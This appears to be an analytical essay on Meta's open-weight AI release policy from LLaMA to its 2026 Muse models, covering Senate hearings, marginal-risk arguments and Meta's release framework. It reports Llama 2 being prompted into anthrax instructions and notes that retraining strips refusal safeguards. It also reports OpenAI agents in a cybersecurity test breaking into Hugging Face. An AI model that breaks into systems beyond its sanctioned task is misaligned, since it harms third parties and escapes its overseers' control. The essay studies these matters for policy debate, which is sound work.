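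The search engine is a poor comparison for some crimes. Fraudsters usually have enough information, but they need time to write to thousands of people and keep up conversations with those who reply, and a search engine can't do either task for them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar point about elections at a hearing of Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee that July. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said that someone could have a model study everything a person had published, write disinformation tailored to that person, and do the same for a million people "before lunch".

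Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This standard is close to Zuckerberg's, but it covers the whole release, including whatever outsiders do with the weights.

How risky LLaMA's release looked depended on which existing tools it was compared with. Releasing LLaMA looked reckless when the senators compared it with ChatGPT, but ordinary when Manning compared it with GPT-NeoX and Falcon. Manning's comparison is the better guide to what one more open model adds, but it works less well if developers keep relying on it. Once LLaMA is public, it becomes an existing tool, and each slightly better model adds only a little to the one before. Developers could justify every release this way and still, over several years, make something far more dangerous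 available to everyone.

Researchers can also measure marginal risk, at least for some tasks, by giving one group of people a model and the internet, giving another group only the internet, and comparing their results. The senators' test had no internet-only group. Zuckerberg offered no such comparison for LLaMA either, so his confidence that the models of the time were safe to release rested mostly on their size and on how far they were from superintelligence.

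### The Senate returns to open models

The July 25 hearing was mostly about AI regulation in general, but Blumenthal raised LLaMA near the end. He said Meta had released the first version without much consideration of risk and that business decisions might be driving its agenda. He didn't mention any reply to the letter.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers whose work made modern AI possible, had already told the senators that training a large model might cost a hundred million dollars, while retraining a public one to act as an internet troll would be very cheap. His immediate remedy was to "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". Only a few companies could make them, so he thought government could act here. He had supported open source throughout his career and said only a tiny minority of open code could be dangerous. For that minority, he wanted governments to define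 what counts as dangerous and have models carefully evaluated before release.

Russell wanted developers to bear some of the liability. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, he said, a warning on the packet wouldn't excuse the company.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, partly agreed with Zuckerberg about the present. He said the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited", and that there was room for small and medium-sized ones, but he objected to where open models were heading. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so Amodei, like Zuckerberg, had a commercial interest in the question.

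But Amodei also had evidence directly relevant to the comparison with Google. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. He testified that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and that the AI tools of 2023 could supply part of it, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He expected AI systems to be able to supply all of it within two to three years. If he was right about what Google lacked, "the information is out there" was already not quite true for the most dangerous subjects. Amodei called this a medium-term risk, between the misinformation of the day and the long-term threat from autonomous AI, and it had no obvious place in Zuckerberg's division between familiar crimes now and superintelligence later.

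Hawley was at least as worried about power as about misuse. He told the witnesses that AI in the hands of two or three corporations would be "the true nightmare". Zuckerberg presented open release as a way to prevent that concentration, but Hawley counted Meta among the companies he feared. Confino (2023) reported in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* that Hawley called the private Senate forum on September 13, which Zuckerberg and other technology executives attended, "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age".

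In his prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), Zuckerberg agreed that Congress should engage with AI "to support innovation and safeguards". During the discussion, according to two senators who were there, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said engineers working for him had got Llama 2 to explain in detail how to make anthrax as a weapon. Zuckerberg answered that people could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris disagreed, and said that even if they could, it would be less detailed than Llama 2's explanation.

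Zuckerberg was applying the next-best-alternative standard to an open model. Harris accepted the standard but disputed the facts. To settle the dispute, an expert would have had to check whether the instructions were correct and whether they added anything to public information. Amodei's testimony gives some reason to doubt that they would have worked, since Llama 2 was less capable than Anthropic's best models, and even the tools Anthropic had studied were unreliable. But his testimony does not support the claim that YouTube was just as good.

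Accounts differ on how the room reacted to it. One of the senators remembered it as one of the few moments that got people's attention, while Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims* reports that the audience laughed at Zuckerberg's rebuttal. Nobody seems to have pursued the question, and the senator recalled that the meeting went straight on to the next speaker.

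## Open for now: the condition about superintelligence

Zuckerberg's answer about YouTube works only for a model that can tell people little they couldn't already find out. He never claimed that openness would be right for every model. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he was "quite confident" only about releasing current models openly. He thought openness would probably still be right as models approached superintelligence, but he had "not decided on that yet".

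With this condition, he could take fears about superintelligence seriously without changing anything Meta was doing in 2023. This position is reasonable if models are far from that danger and somebody will notice when they get close.

### How far away?

Zuckerberg's main evidence was size. He understood GPT-4 to be about ten times bigger than the largest LLaMA, though OpenAI hadn't published the figure. He said the same of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights, about eight times as many as the largest LLaMA. If those models weren't superintelligent, LLaMA certainly wasn't. Hardly anyone disputed that, but he also told Fridman that once he realized how small Meta's models were, he had spent most of his time on nearer dangers such as fraud.

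The number of weights is a poor measure of what a model can do, as Meta had shown when LLaMA-13B beat the much larger GPT-3. In April 2024, Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the smallest Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, was nearly as powerful as the biggest Llama 2, which had 70 billion. The 70-billion version of Llama 3 scored about 82 percent on MMLU, compared with 63.4 percent for the slightly smaller LLaMA-65B, though Meta may not have tested them in quite the same way. Meta had trained the newer model on about ten times as much text, and it was still improving when Meta stopped training.

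A model can also do better with the same weights if it has more time to work on a problem. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the announcement of its strongest models, compares scores at several levels of reasoning effort. It is also no longer obvious which weights to count when measuring a model's size. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. Its total makes it bigger than Zuckerberg thought GPT-4 was in 2023, but it uses about a third fewer weights per token than LLaMA-65B.

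His other evidence was the history of the field. When Fridman asked what year superintelligence would arrive, Zuckerberg called any answer "pure speculation" and described two extremes. One or two more breakthroughs like the recent one might produce something far more advanced, or researchers might wait five, ten or fifteen years for the next big idea. He guessed that progress would be on the slower side. But he wouldn't say how many breakthroughs general intelligence needed, "because no one knows", and that makes it hard to be confident that many remain.

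By August 2026, Zuckerberg expected people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years".

He also made it hard to tell what would count as superintelligence. He told Fridman that a company, or the stock market, already shows more than human intelligence. He told Dwarkesh Patel that there is no single threshold of intelligence, because people have different skills and AI will surpass them one ability at a time. Both views are sensible, but they leave no obvious point at which Meta would have to reconsider open release.

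### Intelligence and autonomy

Zuckerberg thought that people who argue about AI safety tend to confuse intelligence with autonomy. In the brain, he said, an older and simpler part supplies the basic impulses, and the neocortex works out how to satisfy them. A very intelligent AI might serve people in the same way, as an extension of their neocortex. A virus, biological or digital, isn't intelligent, but it spreads by itself and can do a lot of harm. He concluded that society should learn to govern autonomy before building systems that have goals and make many decisions on their own.

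Intelligence and autonomy are different, and a model that answers a question and stops is less worrying than the same model working unsupervised for days with access to a bank account. The virus example shows that autonomy can be dangerous without intelligence, but it doesn't rule out danger from an intelligent model that lacks autonomy, because a person can supply the bad intentions.

The brain analogy is less reassuring than Zuckerberg intended. He describes the part of the brain that gives the neocortex its goals as primitive. If AI works the same way, someone with a very capable model could make it autonomous by adding only something simple.

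To build an AI agent, developers typically write a program that gives a model a goal and lets it choose an action, such as searching the web or running a command. The program then shows the model the result and prompts it for the next action, repeating this until the task is done. The maker of a closed model can restrict the tools and cut off a user whose agent is doing harm. But anyone with a model's weights can write their own program, choose any goal and tools, and fine-tune the model to be a better agent, so Meta can't openly release an intelligent model and prevent people from making it autonomous. Governments could still regulate what people do with agents, as Zuckerberg suggested.

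Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents the model as built for coding and agentic work and good at long tasks. In Meta's tests, the model ran entirely on desktop computers, where it fixed bugs and added features in a phone app and edited video frame by frame. It can run on two high-end Macs without relying on a service that Meta could switch off.

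Zuckerberg's view of autonomy has also shifted since 2023, when he wanted the rules for it to come first. In his August 2026 essay he discussed AI systems that improve themselves, which he said by definition pursue their own goals. He wanted labs to watch them carefully, but wrote that letting an AI direct its own goals "is not inherently harmful by itself" as long as people overall keep more power.

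The rules had not come by July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Zuckerberg cited the break-in in his essay as an example of open models helping a company patch its systems. The newsletter Platformer objected that he was treating AI safety as a question of who has power, when the more urgent question was whether people can control the systems they build.

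### Releases that can't be undone

Meta can stop releasing models whenever it likes, but it can't take back the ones it has released. Those models may also become more capable as outsiders retrain them and connect them to better tools, so a model that was far from dangerous at release may not remain so. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues recommended in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers and governments accept that some highly capable models will be too risky to release openly, at least at first. Waiting keeps a model from everyone who would have used it well, but Meta could still release it at any time.

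Zuckerberg also didn't say what would make him decide against a release. Without the kind of threshold that the senators and Yoshua Bengio wanted, Meta could keep concluding that it wasn't yet time to withhold a model, and people outside the company couldn't show that it was wrong. "We haven't made a decision yet", Zuckerberg told Fridman. Meta would make that decision itself, although a mistake would also affect everyone else.

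Zuckerberg had a fair reply to the demand for a threshold. "We don't have to necessarily just debate that in theory right now," he said, because people would have time to discuss it and would learn from what happened in between. A threshold chosen in 2023 might well have been a bad one. If Meta had adopted the size limit the senators suggested, Llama 3 would have made it out of date within a year. Judging each model individually also avoids holding back harmless models out of fear of what later ones might do.

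This approach depends on getting the evidence in time. For fraud it probably would arrive soon enough, because fraud is common, victims report it, and society can survive a bad release. Biological weapons are a harder case. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that there were few precedents for judging how likely such attacks were, and that the strategy should change "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". An open model could not be withdrawn by then.

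Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose fears Fridman had raised with Zuckerberg, would object to learning as we go. He expects methods that control weak AI systems to fail on systems much smarter than people, and he doesn't think humanity would get a second try. If he is right, a long series of harmless releases is very weak evidence that releasing a superintelligent system would be safe. Many researchers think he is far too certain, but Zuckerberg didn't argue against him on this point.

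### From Llama 3 to Muse

Zuckerberg repeated the condition on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said he was inclined to keep releasing models but hadn't committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would hold one back if some qualitative change in its abilities made release irresponsible. This version is slightly better because it ties the decision to what a model can do, though Meta would still decide when release was irresponsible.

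His July 2024 essay on open source was bolder. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his view that open source AI "will be safer than the alternatives". He argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can keep bad actors with less of it in check. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, replied in Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. More computing power also protects against only some threats. It helps a government find holes in software before criminals do, but it can't do much for people who have already caught an engineered disease.

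By July 2025, Zuckerberg was more cautious. He wrote in a memo, quoted by Fortune, that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Engadget thought he was preparing for a future in which Meta's best AI would be much less open. He wasn't breaking a promise, though, since he had told Fridman in 2023 that "novel risks" would appear as models got closer to superintelligence.

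In 2026 Meta began releasing a new family of models called Muse, but kept the weights of the first one, Muse Spark, private. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes the model as a first step in scaling toward "personal superintelligence".

| Date (2026) | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Kept them private |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | Released them |
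| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Would not say whether it would release them |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder | Kept them private, with no word on a later release |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | Released them |

In his essay of August 10, Zuckerberg could have settled the question he had left open. He now thought superintelligence was near, and he argued more strongly than ever for spreading it widely. He wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argued, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong. But if everyone had one, he thought trials would be fairer than they are today.

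But Meta can give everyone access to a superintelligent lawyer without releasing the model's weights. Most of what Zuckerberg promised in the essay, such as personal agents and free versions for billions of people, is access to services that Meta would run. He said only that Meta would "resume releasing some" open models soon, and he still didn't say whether it would publish the weights of a superintelligent one.

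Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment". He wanted governments to help bring about a pause in advanced AI development instead. A pause would at least provide the time for debate that Zuckerberg had expected in 2023. Zuckerberg now opposed any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month", because he feared foreign models would get ahead.

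In October, Meta released the weights of a model weaker than its best. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Muse Spark Open was most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score by about one point on a broad index of AI ability. If so, Meta had still not released the weights of version 1.3. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta had declined in September to commit to releasing them. Lambert also ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which came out in July and August. The release therefore probably added little marginal risk from anyone willing to use a Chinese model.

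### Meta's rules for release

Meta now has written rules for these decisions. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it published in April 2026 to replace an earlier version, covers catastrophic risks from cyberattacks, from chemical and biological weapons, and from people losing control of AI. Staff first test a model without its safeguards. They ask whether it could substantially contribute to any of a list of scenarios, such as a small group with little skill carrying out complex biological work. Then they give it one of three ratings:

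- **Moderate or lower:** The model couldn't substantially contribute to any scenario, and Meta may deploy it.
- **High:** It could contribute if deployed, so Meta must first add safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** Even developing it further could contribute, or deploying it would make a scenario possible that otherwise wouldn't be, and Meta can't reduce that risk. Meta may continue only if it can bring the danger within acceptable limits.

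In one of Meta's tests, a model gets ten tries at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If it solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower for the main kinds of cyberattack. Otherwise, it faces more realistic tests, such as breaking into a company-sized network without setting off an alarm.

For open releases, Meta assumes that an attacker can retrain the model. Its own staff also train the model in the dangerous subject to see how capable it could become. This is the right test for open weights, and much better than anything Zuckerberg described in 2023. If Meta takes the test seriously, it should not openly release most models rated high, because many of its safeguards are refusals, which retraining can remove. In one example from the framework, a model must refuse or safely answer at least 80 percent of a set of requests related to biological weapons,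 and 40 percent when testers use common tricks to get around its safeguards. Passing these tests is little evidence of how the model will behave after someone retrains it.

Under the framework, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk decides whether to deploy a model, with general oversight by the board. Zuckerberg went further in August, writing that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" and that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. This is a clear improvement on Llama 2, when Zuckerberg made the decision himself. But he controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the board, and he didn't say what would happen if the directors found that a release didn't meet the criteria.

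Meta says Muse Spark Open met its framework's thresholds for release. The company also recommends that people who deploy the model add their own guardrails.

### Principle or competition?

Zuckerberg's record since 2023 fits a principle applied case by case. He never promised to release everything, and Meta has opened smaller or older models while keeping its strongest one closed. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and tested it against written criteria. A company that had become less sure about openness as its models improved might act the same way.

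The record also fits a policy driven by competition, which explains the timing better. Fortune reported that Meta's essay on its return to open models presented them as critical to challenging Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to Lambert, without Muse Spark Open and another American release that week, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been ahead of the best Western one. Meta published Muse Spark Open's weights three days after announcing the stronger Muse Wonder, and at least nine weeks after it had Muse Spark 1.2, although the safety training may account for some of that delay. Under the license, companies with revenue above $20 million a month also need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model.

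Zuckerberg's account of the competition also changed. In 2024 he wrote that releasing a given model "isn't giving away a massive advantage", but in August 2026 he called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep its newest model to itself, whether or not the model is dangerous.

On both readings, we would expect Meta to keep its strongest model closed, since that model is likely to be both the most dangerous and the most valuable. To tell the readings apart, we would need a case where safety and business interests conflict, such as Meta withholding a model because it failed a safety test, despite having every commercial reason to release it. Muse Wonder isn't such a case. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta hadn't said whether it would publish the weights when it announced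 the model, so it had given no safety reason for keeping them. None of this shows that Zuckerberg was insincere in 2023, but his condition was so loose that almost any pattern of releases would have satisfied it.
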